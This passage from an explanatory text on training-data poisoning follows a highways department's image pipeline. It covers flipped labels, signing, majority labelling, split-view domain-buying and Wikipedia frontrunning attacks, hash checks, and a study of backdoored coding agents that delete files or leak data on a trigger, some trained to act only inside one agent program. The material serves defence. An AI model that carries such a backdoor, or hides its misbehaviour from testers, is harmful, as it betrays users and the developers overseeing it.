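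Filtering samples before the vote can strengthen the guarantee. If a filter removes 90% of poisoned samples and the vote can withstand 120, an attacker would need to submit about 1,200. But the filter must evaluate each sample independently, using rules the department fixed beforehand. The spectral method scores samples using the whole class, so one added sample could change which clean samples it removes from many groups, letting the attacker influence more than one vote per sample.

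## Trusting labels and datasets supplied by others

The highways department gets its labels from an outside firm and its snow scenes from a vendor. If both sign their deliveries, the department can check who supplied the data, but the bribed labeller's false labels would also carry valid signatures.

The labelling firm's signature is still worth having, because the firm can't easily deny later that it delivered those labels. If the firm signs each batch with one company key, the department can trace a false label only to the firm, which may employ hundreds of people. If workers instead sign each label as they enter it, the department can trace a false label to one account, and a manager can't change a label afterwards without being noticed. Resale weakens the evidence, because the vendor's signature identifies only the vendor, even if it bought 10,000 of its snow scenes from a subcontractor.

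False labels are one of the older forms of poisoning. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes 2011 experiments by Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines, an earlier type of classifier. The researchers changed some labels at random and chose others to do as much harm as possible. The chosen changes worked even against training methods designed to be robust. The survey points out that this kind of attack adds nothing unusual to the sample itself.

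### Relabelling lorries as cars

Dahme's acoustic experiment is similar to the department's own problem. His recordings came from fixed microphones at junctions with traffic lights, and each contained a single vehicle of one of six kinds.

| Vehicle | Recordings (approximate) | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 8,100 | 84.4% |
| Tram | 600 | 6.3% |
| Lorry | 260 | 2.7% |
| Bus | 260 | 2.7% |
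| Motorcycle | 250 | 2.6% |
| Bicycle | 220 | 2.3% |

He turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is from moment to moment, and trained a small image network on the pictures. He imagines an attacker, such as a compromised labelling vendor, who can edit any unsigned file in the process, including the spreadsheet of labels. The attacker picks lorry recordings at random and changes their labels to "car", leaving the sound untouched.

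Dahme tried three doses, with three training runs at each. The percentages in the second column below assume his figure of about 182 lorries in the training set.

| Labels changed | As a share of the training lorries | Overall accuracy | Test lorries classified as cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 26% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 53% | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 105% | 86.4% | 95.7% |

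### How much accuracy a lost class can cost

Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies on the separate classes, weighted by each class's share of the test set. For six classes with shares s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>6</sub> and accuracies a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>6</sub>,

overall accuracy = s<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + … + s<sub>6</sub>a<sub>6</sub>

If an attack lowers the accuracy on lorries from a to a′ and leaves the other classes alone, only one term changes. The fall in overall accuracy is

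s × (a − a′) ≤ s

because a can't be more than 1 and a′ can't be less than 0. For the lorries, s is 2.7%, which gives the limit of 2.7 percentage points. The bound holds for any model and any kind of sensor, so Dahme expects the same problem with pedestrians in thermal images and cyclists in radar data, which are also rare and important.

But he overstates the case when he calls such attacks "provably invisible" to anyone who monitors overall accuracy. The bound limits how far accuracy falls, and whether anyone notices depends on how much accuracy varies for other reasons. If a department tests on 200,000 photographs, 1% of them showing lorries, misclassifying every lorry would lower accuracy by up to one percentage point. The random choice of test photographs would shift the result by only about 0.15 points either way. Differences between training runs would add to that, but the department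 could measure them by training the model several times. The main difficulty is that it needs a clean model for comparison, and it has never had one if the labels were false from the start.

The department can also choose the shares in the formula. If it tests on equal numbers of all six kinds of vehicle, failing on lorries lowers the score by up to 16.7 points instead of 2.7.

### Doubts about the 48 labels

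The bound follows from arithmetic, so it would hold even if the experiment had failed. The evidence that 48 changed labels caused the failure is weaker than it looks.

Answering "car" every time would be correct for about 84% of the recordings. Dahme's clean network scored only 87.6%, so it may have learned rather little about the rarer vehicles. He reports that this network mistook "≈0%" of lorries for cars, but he gives no range and does not report how many lorries it classified correctly.

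That missing figure matters because the reported accuracies are hard to reconcile with a clean network that recognised lorries well. If the clean network had classified nearly all of them correctly, a poisoned network that got 95.7% of them wrong should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Overall accuracy didn't fall with 48 changed labels, and fell by 1.2 points at the highest dose. Either the poisoned network improved on other vehicles by almost exactly the same amount, or the clean one was already bad at recognising lorries, perhaps because it classified them as buses.

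The highest dose raises another problem, because Dahme reports relabelling 192 lorries and the training set has only 182. Since 192 is 2% of all 9,600 recordings, he seems to have calculated it from the whole dataset instead of counting the labels that changed. If his program relabelled every training lorry, the network had no examples of the class left. Yet it did no worse on lorries than the network that still had about 134 correctly labelled ones.

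Those 134 outnumbered the false labels by almost three to one. If lorries sounded clearly different from cars, a network trained on that mixture should still have answered "lorry" most of the time. It could plausibly answer "car" if many of the thousands of cars in the training set sounded much like lorries, but then the clean network should have confused them too.

The test set was also small. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of about 39 lorries, so each lorry accounts for about 2.6 percentage points. Running the training three times doesn't enlarge the test set.

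Dahme ran a second experiment in which he also stamped a white square on the corner of each relabelled spectrogram as a trigger. The network misclassified 94.87% of the lorries as cars, both with and without the square. He concludes that the trigger is redundant when the targeted class is so rare, because the false labels alone ruin the network's ability to recognise lorries. That may be right, but the result would be the same if the network recognised lorries poorly even without the false labels.

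He acknowledges that he tested only one small network and that the size of the lorry class partly explains the high success rate. Publishing the clean network's predictions for each kind of vehicle would settle most of these doubts. Until then, 48 is better treated as an illustration than a measured threshold.

### False labels before and after signing

Dahme proposes that each stage of the pipeline sign its output before the next stage uses it, with a Merkle root to identify the exact contents of the finished dataset. For the department's labels, the effect of this remedy depends on when the false label enters the pipeline.

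| What the attacker does | Does the signed pipeline catch it? |
|---|---|
| Breaks into storage and edits the label file after the firm has signed it | Yes, the signature no longer matches |
| Replaces a finished training file after the department has fixed the Merkle root | Yes, the root changes |
| Works for the labelling firm and types false labels, which the firm signs | No |
| Steals the firm's key and signs an altered label file | No |
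| Edits labels that arrive unsigned, before the department signs them | No |

In his comparison of defences, Dahme marks signed files as detecting both of his attacks. This is correct if the attacker is an intruder, but not if it is the compromised vendor he also considers. He also marks a plain table of results for each class as detecting the false labels, which suggests he is wrong to conclude that cryptographic checks like signing are the only reliable defence.

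The department can shorten the unprotected period by asking workers to sign labels as they type them. It can't eliminate that period, because a dishonest worker acts before any signature exists. Someone has to check the labels to catch that worker.

### Accuracy by class and hidden test items

Scoring each class separately takes the least work of these checks. If a model has stopped recognising lorries, its lorry score will show this at once, however few lorries the dataset contains. To detect smaller changes, the test set needs enough lorries. For a model that is right about 90% of lorries, a test on 39 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, while a test on 400 has a margin of about three. Someone other than the suspected supplier must label the test photographs, as when the department tests each supplier's samples together.

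The accuracy bound also applies within a class. If one lorry in a hundred has a green triangle on its door, a model that misses all the marked lorries loses at most one percentage point of accuracy on lorries. The department could score lorries with triangles separately if it knew to look for them, but the attacker chooses the trigger and will prefer one the department hasn't thought of. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the same difficulty with language models. Dahme also says that per-class scores detect plain false labels but not a backdoor.

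Scores by class test the finished model. The department can also test the labellers before any training takes place, by hiding photographs whose correct labels it already knows among the ones it sends to the firm. A worker who mislabels a share f of the photographs will get at least one of k hidden ones wrong with probability

1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

Someone who relabelled about 26% of lorries, the rate in Dahme's smallest attack, would get at least one of ten hidden lorries wrong 95% of the time. Only lorries would reveal this relabelling, though, and if the hidden photographs had the same mix of vehicles as Dahme's dataset, the department would have to hide about 370 to include ten lorries. It makes more sense to hide mostly the rare kinds of vehicle that matter.

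An honest worker who mislabels 2% of lorries has an 18% chance of getting at least one of ten wrong, so the department shouldn't accuse anyone over a single error. With 30 hidden lorries, it would expect about eight wrong answers from the dishonest worker and fewer than one from an honest colleague.

The department will not catch the bribed labeller who mislabels only lorries with green triangles unless one of the hidden photographs shows such a lorry. Hidden photographs also stop working once workers can recognise them, for example because the department reuses the same ten or takes them from a different camera. The department should regularly choose new ones from the ordinary supply.

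### Several labels for each photograph

A more general defence is to have several people label each photograph and take the majority answer. The department doesn't need to guess the trigger, because an honest worker who sees a lorry with a green triangle will type "lorry".

With three independent annotators, each corrupt with probability p, the majority is corrupt if two or all three of them are:

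3p<sup>2</sup>(1 − p) + p<sup>3</sup>

If p is 10%, this comes to 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8%. Using five annotators would reduce it to about 0.9%. Both figures apply if the corrupt annotators work together and enter the same false label.

The effect of this 2.8% chance depends on how the department assigns the work. If the same three people label everything, there is a 2.8% chance that an attacker controls the labels for the whole dataset. If the department draws three people at random for each photograph from a large pool in which one in ten is corrupt, the attacker controls the labels on about 2.8% of the photographs. Of 300 lorries with green triangles, about eight would be labelled "car", compared with about 30 if each photograph had one annotator. Backdoors seem to need a minimum number of poisoned samples, and random assignment may keep the attacker below it. Random assignment also makes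 corrupt workers easier to find. When a corrupt worker mislabels a photograph, there is an 81% chance that both colleagues are honest and outvote them. If labels are signed, the department can count how often each person is outvoted, and on what kind of photograph.

All this depends on the annotators being independent. If all three work for one vendor, and the vendor is corrupt with probability 10%, the majority is corrupt 10% of the time, and the department has paid for three annotators but is no better protected than with one. Partial dependence also raises the risk. If half of each annotator's 10% risk comes from the shared vendor and the rest from personal dishonesty, the majority is corrupt about 5.8% of the time, roughly double the figure for independent annotators.

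Using annotators from different firms doesn't guarantee independence either. Many labelling tools suggest an answer for the worker to accept or correct, and if two firms use the same tool, a hurried worker at each may accept the same wrong suggestion. The firms may also hire from the same online pool of workers. If someone alters the department's written instructions so that small lorries count as cars, every honest annotator will supply the false label.

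Labelling two million photographs three times takes six million labels, so the department will want a cheaper check. Checking only the photographs labelled "lorry" would miss the lorries falsely labelled "car". The department could instead send a random 1% of the collection, or 20,000 photographs, to a second firm. If 300 labels are false, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one, but on average it will include only three. If the two firms honestly disagree about 1% of photographs, the department will have to distinguish those three from about 200 honest disagreements.

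It would probably be better to choose the photographs for checking with a model trained only on other suppliers' labels. If that model classifies a photograph as a lorry but the firm's worker labelled it "car", a second firm checks it. Like outlier detection, this directs people to suspicious samples, but it will miss any mislabelled photographs that the model also gets wrong.

Collecting extra labels from other annotators helps detect poisoned samples only when the original labels are wrong. If a vendor's snow scenes contain a trigger but are correctly labeled, honest annotators will confirm the labels, however many of them check.

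### Recorded tasks for coding agents

Some purchased data has no one-word label that a second worker could check. One example is the data used to train coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit software with little supervision. Developers often train these agents on recordings of a stronger model doing the same work. Each recording can run to many steps, and an attacker needs to change only one of them.

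On 12 November 2026, Minnich and colleagues, security researchers at Microsoft, warned in a post that poisoned datasets and checkpoints could lead to remote code execution, in which a stranger's commands run on the user's machine. Three of them also worked with researchers at Northeastern University on an experimental study, *Kerkoporta*. In it, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two models that anyone can download, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They started from about 2,400 recordings of correctly solved tasks and added poisoned ones. When a trigger appeared in something the agent read, the model was meant to take a harmful action, such as deleting the user's files, leaking data or giving the attacker access.

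They tested the agents on tasks like those in the training data and on five widely used software projects that the models had not trained on.

| Poisoned recordings per 100 clean ones | Number of poisoned recordings | Attack success on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | up to about 240 | 0% |
| 25 | about 600 | 33–63% |
| 50 | about 1,200 | 84–95% |

The top row covers only one of the three harmful actions. On familiar tasks, the attack worked at least 86% of the time at both higher doses. Without the trigger, the agents almost never took the harmful action.

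The proportions are far larger than the 0.00016% in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but the numbers of poisoned samples are closer. Pallakonda and colleagues needed roughly 750 to 1,000 poisoned samples to teach a model a hidden extra action, which is about the number at which this attack started to work. Syros and colleagues kept the amount of clean data fixed, so their results can't show whether the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned samples or their share of the data. They also caution against comparing their rates with those of Hu and colleagues, who poisoned web text. Hu and colleagues' attack used about 500,000 documents at its full dose, but the attacker did not need to take part in the later training.

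The attacker in the Microsoft study chooses all the training data, runs the fine-tuning and publishes the finished model. Someone who only sells recordings to a developer can't decide what else goes into the training set or how the developer trains. The results therefore apply most directly to downloaded models, and to purchased datasets mainly when one supplier provides most of the material.

Ordinary performance tests were of little use for detecting the poison. Fine-tuning lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, from 42.9% to 38.1%. A short period of further training that rewarded the model for solving tasks raised it to 40.9%. On a second benchmark, the model ended up scoring higher than the original. Syros and colleagues say this further training recovers most or all of the loss, but for the larger model that is true only if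 runs that hit the time limit are excluded. With those included, its SWE-bench score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there after the further training. Even that drop wouldn't be evidence of poison, since fine-tuning small models on clean recordings can also make them worse. The backdoors worked about as well after the extra training as before it, so a developer can't count on further clean training to remove one.

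In each poisoned recording, the model's written reasoning openly mentioned the trigger and the harmful action. When the researchers left those passages out, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. A buyer who searched the reasoning in a purchased dataset would have a fair chance of finding this particular attack. Relying on such a search for long would be unwise, because Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looks harmless.

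They call for more attention to model provenance, screening of a model's behaviour, tests in the software that will run the agent, sandboxing, and giving the agent as few permissions as possible. Provenance has the same limit as the labelling firm's signature, because it can show who published a model but not that the model is free of backdoors. There is no established way to certify that.

The advice to test in the intended software is based on an experiment in which the researchers trained some models to misbehave only inside one program, Anthropic's Claude Code. The trigger worked there 63% of the time for the smaller model and 95% for the larger one. It never worked in a rival program, so a buyer who tested the model only in that program would not have seen the misbehavior, even with the right trigger.

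Sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment) and tight permissions can help even if nobody has found the backdoor. The highways department could need both if one of its programmers uses a downloaded model to maintain the resizing script. The agent should work on a separate copy of the script, with no access to the photographs, the signing keys or the internet, and a person should read its changes before the department approves and hashes the new version.

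## Collecting data from web pages that can change

The highways department has few snow scenes, so it might look for more on the web. Public image datasets list hundreds of millions of pictures, but most provide a web address for each picture instead of the picture itself, along with a caption taken from the page where it appeared. Everyone who uses such a dataset has to download the pictures from the original websites. Publishers distribute addresses because the largest collections would fill hundreds of terabytes, and because copyright and privacy law make it risky to hand out copies.

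The department can hash each picture as it arrives and add it to the Merkle tree. But it may be downloading the pictures years after the publisher collected them, and a website can send a different file for each request. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that exploit such delays. Anthropic considers getting material into the dataset the attacker's main difficulty. These attacks remove much of that difficulty, because the attacker can find out in advance which pages the dataset will include.

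### Buying an expired domain

The holder of a domain name must pay to renew it. If the payments stop, anyone else can register the name and control every web address under it. When someone then requests a picture from one of those addresses, the new holder can send any picture they choose, even though the published table hasn't changed. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later downloader see different content at the same address. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, since every later download will include the replacement.

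The attacker can't alter the captions, which are in the published table, but this hardly hinders an attack on the department. The attacker looks for expired domains whose pictures have captions such as "car in snow", and serves pictures of lorries with a green triangle on the door instead. The department gets the same false labels that the bribed labeller would have supplied.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets to find out how many pictures an attacker could replace. They ran the lookups from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found nothing. They then checked which expired names a registrar would sell immediately, leaving out those held by speculators. The table shows six of the datasets.

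| Dataset | Released | Pictures listed | On expired domains | Replaceable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
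| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but even a new one has some. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains had expired in that time.

An attacker on a small budget would first buy the domains that host the most pictures per dollar. At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 pictures.

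### Downloads the attack could have reached

A laboratory that downloaded LAION-400M in 2021 and kept its copy is safe from anyone who bought a domain in 2022. The attack therefore matters only if people keep downloading old datasets. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded requests to them for a year, starting in August 2022. Their servers answered every request for a picture with an error message, so the study didn't poison anyone's data.

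The researchers' domains received about 15 million requests each month, many of them from search engines and other programs that were not downloading the datasets. The researchers counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains, including at least one from each of the six. At least half of that address's requests to the domains also had to be for pictures in the dataset. Even by this strict count, the researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

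"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" (Carlini et al., 2023) tested whether replacing pictures in LAION-400M would affect a model trained on it to match pictures with text. The researchers swapped the pictures only in their own copy of the dataset. For each of ten ordinary words, such as "apple", they chose one unrelated picture and used it to replace 1,000 pictures that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains for sale. After training, the model gave six of the ten chosen pictures the false label. Each set of 1,000 pictures made up only 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for all ten words would have cost at most $1,000.

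A companion test paired ten harmless pictures with captions that LAION-400M marks as unsafe. With the trained model, the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flagged nine of the ten pictures as indecent.

These results show that an attacker can do damage without controlling the captions, but the 60% figure is imprecise because the experiment had only ten targets. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Each attack also targeted only one picture, chosen in advance. Making a model misclassify every lorry with a green triangle would require a trigger that works on new pictures, which the experiment didn't test.

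Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the attack. They searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, for which they had the original files, one domain that hosted more than ten pictures met both conditions, and its new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than four million domains had at least one altered picture. The researchers examined a few thousand of these, including the 700 with the most alterations, and none looked malicious, though they could have missed a small attack.

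### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Other datasets come as finished copies, so buying a domain later doesn't affect them. Wikipedia, for example, forbids programs from crawling the live site and instead publishes complete copies, known as snapshots or dumps, which many developers use for training. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training data for BERT, an early language model.

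Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but editors often undo vandalism within minutes. But if the snapshot program copies the article during those minutes, the snapshot keeps the vandalised version permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for an attack timed to make this happen.

The attacker has to know when the program will reach a particular article. When the researchers studied English Wikipedia, a new snapshot started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several processes ran side by side, each copying its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers, at almost the same pace every time. Wikipedia also published the start time. So if the program copied an article five hours into the last snapshot, it would probably copy it about five hours into the next one:

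t ≈ t<sub>0</sub> + (t<sub>prev</sub> − t<sub>0,prev</sub>)

Here t is when the program will copy the article, t<sub>0</sub> is when the new snapshot starts, and t<sub>prev</sub> and t<sub>0,prev</sub> are the corresponding times for the previous snapshot.

Wikipedia didn't publish t<sub>prev</sub>, but an attacker could estimate it from the public edit history. Suppose the last snapshot includes an edit made to article 5,001 at 14:02 but lacks an edit made to article 5,009 at 14:20. The program must have copied the first article after 14:02 and the second before 14:20. Since it works in order, it copied articles 5,002 to 5,008 between those two times. Carlini and colleagues fitted a straight line through many such intervals to estimate a time for every article.

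On average, these estimates could be wrong by at most 27 minutes. Using them to predict the next snapshot added up to about 30 minutes of error in most cases. An attacker could therefore usually time an edit to within about an hour of the copy.

The researchers thought it would be unethical to vandalise Wikipedia as a test, so they collected all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and searched the editors' comments for words that signal a reversal, such as "rv". About 32% of the reversals came more than an hour after the edit.

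### How the 6.5% estimate works

An early edit gives editors time to undo it, while a late one misses the snapshot. Suppose the attacker makes every edit a fixed number of minutes, a, before or after the predicted time. The share of edits that end up in the snapshot is then the average over all articles of

(1 if the edit comes before the copy, otherwise 0) × (chance that nobody has undone it by then)

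Carlini and colleagues tried many values of a, and the best one gave 6.5%.

This figure is much lower than 32% because nobody knows exactly when each article is copied, and the researchers assumed the worst case for the attacker. They counted an edit as successful only if it was made by the earliest time the program could have copied the article and was still there at the latest possible time. An attacker with better estimates of the copy times would succeed more often, as would one who repeated an edit after editors removed it.

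Other assumptions favour the attacker. The researchers chose the best value of a with hindsight, and ignored the limits and bans that Wikipedia imposes on people who make many bad edits. They don't expect anyone to poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia in practice. The estimate also assumes that editors undo a poisoned edit as fast as the edits in the sample. Editors would probably remove a trigger phrase followed by gibberish sooner than that, and a plausible false statement later.

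The backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment needed 250 poisoned documents. An attacker with a success rate of 6.5% would have to edit about 3,850 Wikipedia articles during one snapshot to plant that many. Wikipedia's editors would surely notice if the edits came from a few accounts. Picking articles that few people watch seems more realistic.

Smaller language editions of Wikipedia are often easier targets. Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 of them more vulnerable than English. The estimated rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, and the pace varies less between snapshots, so attackers can predict the timing better. Developers of models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia because they have less other text.

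### Checking pictures against published hashes

Split-view poisoning has a simple remedy in principle. The publisher hashes each picture when collecting it and adds the hash to the table. Anyone who later downloads the picture hashes it again and discards it if the two hashes differ. With SHA-256, the new owner of a domain can't produce a different picture with the same hash.

The difficulty is that legitimate websites also change their pictures. Carlini and colleagues still had the original Conceptual Captions files from 2018 and downloaded the dataset again in 2023.

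| Conceptual Captions 3M | Pictures |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Same hash as the original | 1.1 million |
| Online, but with a different hash | 1.8 million |

Websites may recompress or crop their pictures, or replace them with larger versions, so a strict check that rejects any changed file would discard 62% of the pictures that were still available. In the 2022 survey, only 1.04% of the dataset, or about 34,000 pictures, was on expired domains that an attacker could have bought. The check would discard more than 50 other pictures for each one that an attacker could have replaced this way.

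Perceptual hashes seem to offer a way round this. COYO-700M includes one for each picture, made with pHash. To make a typical perceptual hash, a program creates a small greyscale version of the picture, measures its broad patterns of light and dark, and records 64 yes-or-no results. Compressing the picture again hardly affects those patterns, so the hash stays the same or nearly the same.

But the same tolerance helps an attacker. A colour picture of 640 by 360 pixels has 691,200 brightness values, and the attacker has to satisfy only 64 conditions to match its hash to another picture's. Software can adjust a poisoned picture a little at a time until its perceptual hash matches the one in the published table. Carlini and colleagues therefore conclude that perceptual hashes would save more pictures but would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

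The department could combine the two kinds of hash by accepting exact matches automatically and having a person look at pictures that match only perceptually. This is a reasonable amount of work for a few thousand snow scenes but impossible for LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues compared the features a neural network extracts from its pictures and found that about 183 million had changed by August 2022, within a year of the dataset's release.

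### Published hashes that nobody checks

LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes open datasets, released a version of LAION-5B with a hash for each entry. The hash covered only the web address and the caption, so the check would still have passed if someone had replaced the picture.

PubFig and FaceScrub included hashes of the pictures, but neither dataset had an official download program, so people wrote their own. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each dataset. Only one script per dataset could verify the hashes, and for PubFig the user had to run the check as a separate step.

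Academic reviewers of the study objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that it was missing from every large dataset released in the past decade. Even after they released the first version of their paper, three more large datasets (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) came out without hashes. The reviewers were right that the attack doesn't break any cryptography, but hardly anyone applies the known defence.

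After the researchers contacted the publishers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their pictures: the two Conceptual Captions datasets, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. DataComp CommonPool, which dates from April 2023 and has 12.8 billion samples, also gives a hash for each picture, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), although users still have to download the pictures themselves.

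Most people download such datasets with img2dataset, a free program that accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. Carlini and colleagues added an option to verify hashes, but it is still off by default in version 1.47.0 as of October 2026. The documentation recommends it to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the pictures it drops are still good. LAION-400M's publishers also made using hashes optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

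A developer who forgot to turn on the option can still do part of the check later. By default, img2dataset resizes each picture to fit a 256-pixel square and saves it as a new file, whose hash won't match the published one. But it first computes the SHA-256 hash of the original download and stores it with the caption. If the publisher also used SHA-256, the developer can compare the stored hashes with the published ones and delete the pictures that don't match.

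### When the publisher computed the hashes

A published hash can reveal only changes made to a picture after the publisher computed the hash. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a version of its largest dataset, LAION-5B, without 2,236 links that matched lists of suspected child abuse images. LAION said it had computed hashes for all the original dataset's pictures in early 2023, in response to Carlini and colleagues, and that checking downloaded pictures against these hashes keeps unknown pictures out of a training set.

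However, LAION-5B draws on web pages collected up to September 2022, and LAION's *Questions, answered* says that the organisation discarded the pictures after processing them. If it had to download them again for hashing, a replacement that an attacker had put online before early 2023 would now have an official hash. Carlini and colleagues similarly describe the pictures they hashed for their own backup list as original or "near-original". A publisher can avoid this problem by hashing each picture during the first download.

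The hashes that LAION mentions use MD5, as does the example in img2dataset's documentation. Like SHA-1, MD5 allows an attacker to create two different files with the same hash, so a dishonest website owner could let the publisher collect a harmless picture and later swap in a poisoned one. Someone who buys an expired domain can't do this, because they have to match a hash that already exists.

All these checks assume that the publisher is honest and gives everyone the same table. To make that easier to verify, Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of each dataset's addresses, captions and hashes, similar to the logs that browsers use to detect false website certificates. Like the log in Atlas, this log would make it hard for a publisher to give different customers different tables.

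### Taking snapshots in random order or after a delay

Hashes don't stop frontrunning, because the poisoned article is already in the snapshot that Wikipedia publishes. Everyone who downloads the snapshot gets the same file with the correct hash. The defence has to make it harder for a short-lived edit to get into the snapshot.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order. The attacker would still know the day of the snapshot but not the hour at which the program would copy a particular article. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If the snapshot takes 24 hours and the attacker makes one edit, the chance that the copy falls within those 2.5 hours is

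2.5 / 24 ≈ 10%

Snapshotting the articles in random order would protect about 90% of attacked articles. Spreading the snapshot over 48 hours would raise this to about 95%.

The remaining 10% isn't comparable to the 6.5% estimated for the existing system, because 10% comes from an average and 6.5% is a cautious minimum. Under the existing system, an attacker who could predict the time of each copy more accurately would do much better than 6.5%. Copying pages in a random order prevents attackers from predicting these times.

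The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't restore the edit after editors remove it. Someone with several accounts could restore it each time. Five edits lasting 2.5 hours each would cover 12.5 of the 24 hours, raising the chance of success to about 52%.

Delaying the final snapshot is more effective against malicious edits. Wikipedia would make an initial copy of each article, wait, and then apply any corrections that trusted moderators had made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors reverse 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would reduce the surviving vandalism from 50% to 10%. Wikipedia would ignore changes from ordinary users after the initial copy, so that attackers could not use the delay to repeat their edits or delete good material from the snapshot.

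Neither defence works if nobody notices the edit. An attacker could avoid notice by choosing articles that get little attention or languages with few moderators, or by making many small changes that each look reasonable to a human reader.

Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. Carlini and colleagues report that six datasets added hashes in response to their findings, but they don't report any change to the snapshots. Developers can still protect themselves by using a snapshot that is a few weeks old instead of the newest one. They can search the public edit history for recent changes that editors have since undone, then replace the affected articles with the previous versions.

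The web as a whole has no moderators. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that supplies much of the text for language models, copies billions of pages whose owners may change them at any time for legitimate reasons. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. This would presumably exclude most of the web's original material. Carlini and colleagues leave the details to later work.

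### The Poison Fountain campaign

A website's rightful owner can also serve poisoned data. Poison Fountain, the service whose faulty code passed ordinary curation filters almost as often as real code, encourages owners to do so. The news site Futurism reported its launch in January 2026 and quoted its stated aim, "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told The Register that the people behind it work for large American AI companies.

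To take part, a website owner configures the server to pass requests from any crawler it recognises to Poison Fountain and send back whatever the service generates. Human visitors still see the normal page. This resembles split-view poisoning, but a published hash offers no protection because the crawler receives the poison on its first visit, so the dataset's publisher would hash the poisoned version.

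A blocklist of known poisoned files wouldn't help much, because Poison Fountain generates a new response to each request. Of the 2,000 responses that Zhang and colleagues collected in August 2026, 98% were unique. Blocking the participating websites is more practical, and some are easy to find because their owners announce them on Reddit.

Zhang and colleagues used such announcements to measure how much of this material had reached Common Crawl. They found eight public addresses where people had said they were serving output from Poison Fountain or similar tools. They then downloaded every page that the archive had stored from those addresses between January and June 2026.

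| Source | Copies in the archive | Different documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's own feed | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes, an endless maze of generated pages that traps crawlers | 511 | 495 |
| A similar maze on a blogger's site | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |

All 14 Poison Fountain documents came from the developer's own site. The only independent website on the list that used the service didn't appear in the archive. The campaign seems small, since the developer also wrote more than half of the posts on its Reddit forum.

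Poison Fountain's true reach could be much larger, because the list omits website owners who joined without mentioning it on Reddit, and AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect. It is also unclear whether any Poison Fountain documents have entered a training set. Zhang and colleagues found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models, but that dataset stops at June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed.

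There is even less evidence about the effect on models. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the material, so they can't show that it does any harm. Fourteen documents is far fewer than 250, and even 250 would probably have little effect. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, every poisoned document taught the model the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's documents contain many unrelated faults, such as a made-up baseball team or a program that does the opposite of what it should. These faults are closer to the random corruption that Halder and colleagues studied, where the damage depended on the poisoned share of the data. To poison even 0.1% of a dataset of 100 million documents, the campaign would need to get 100,000 documents into it.

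That could change quickly, because the developer controls what every participating website sends to crawlers. Between February and June 2026, the developer announced 11 new versions of the generator, and none of them required website owners to do anything. If a future version put the same trigger and response into every document, a few hundred copies in a training set might be enough to create a backdoor.

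## Signing data inside the sensor

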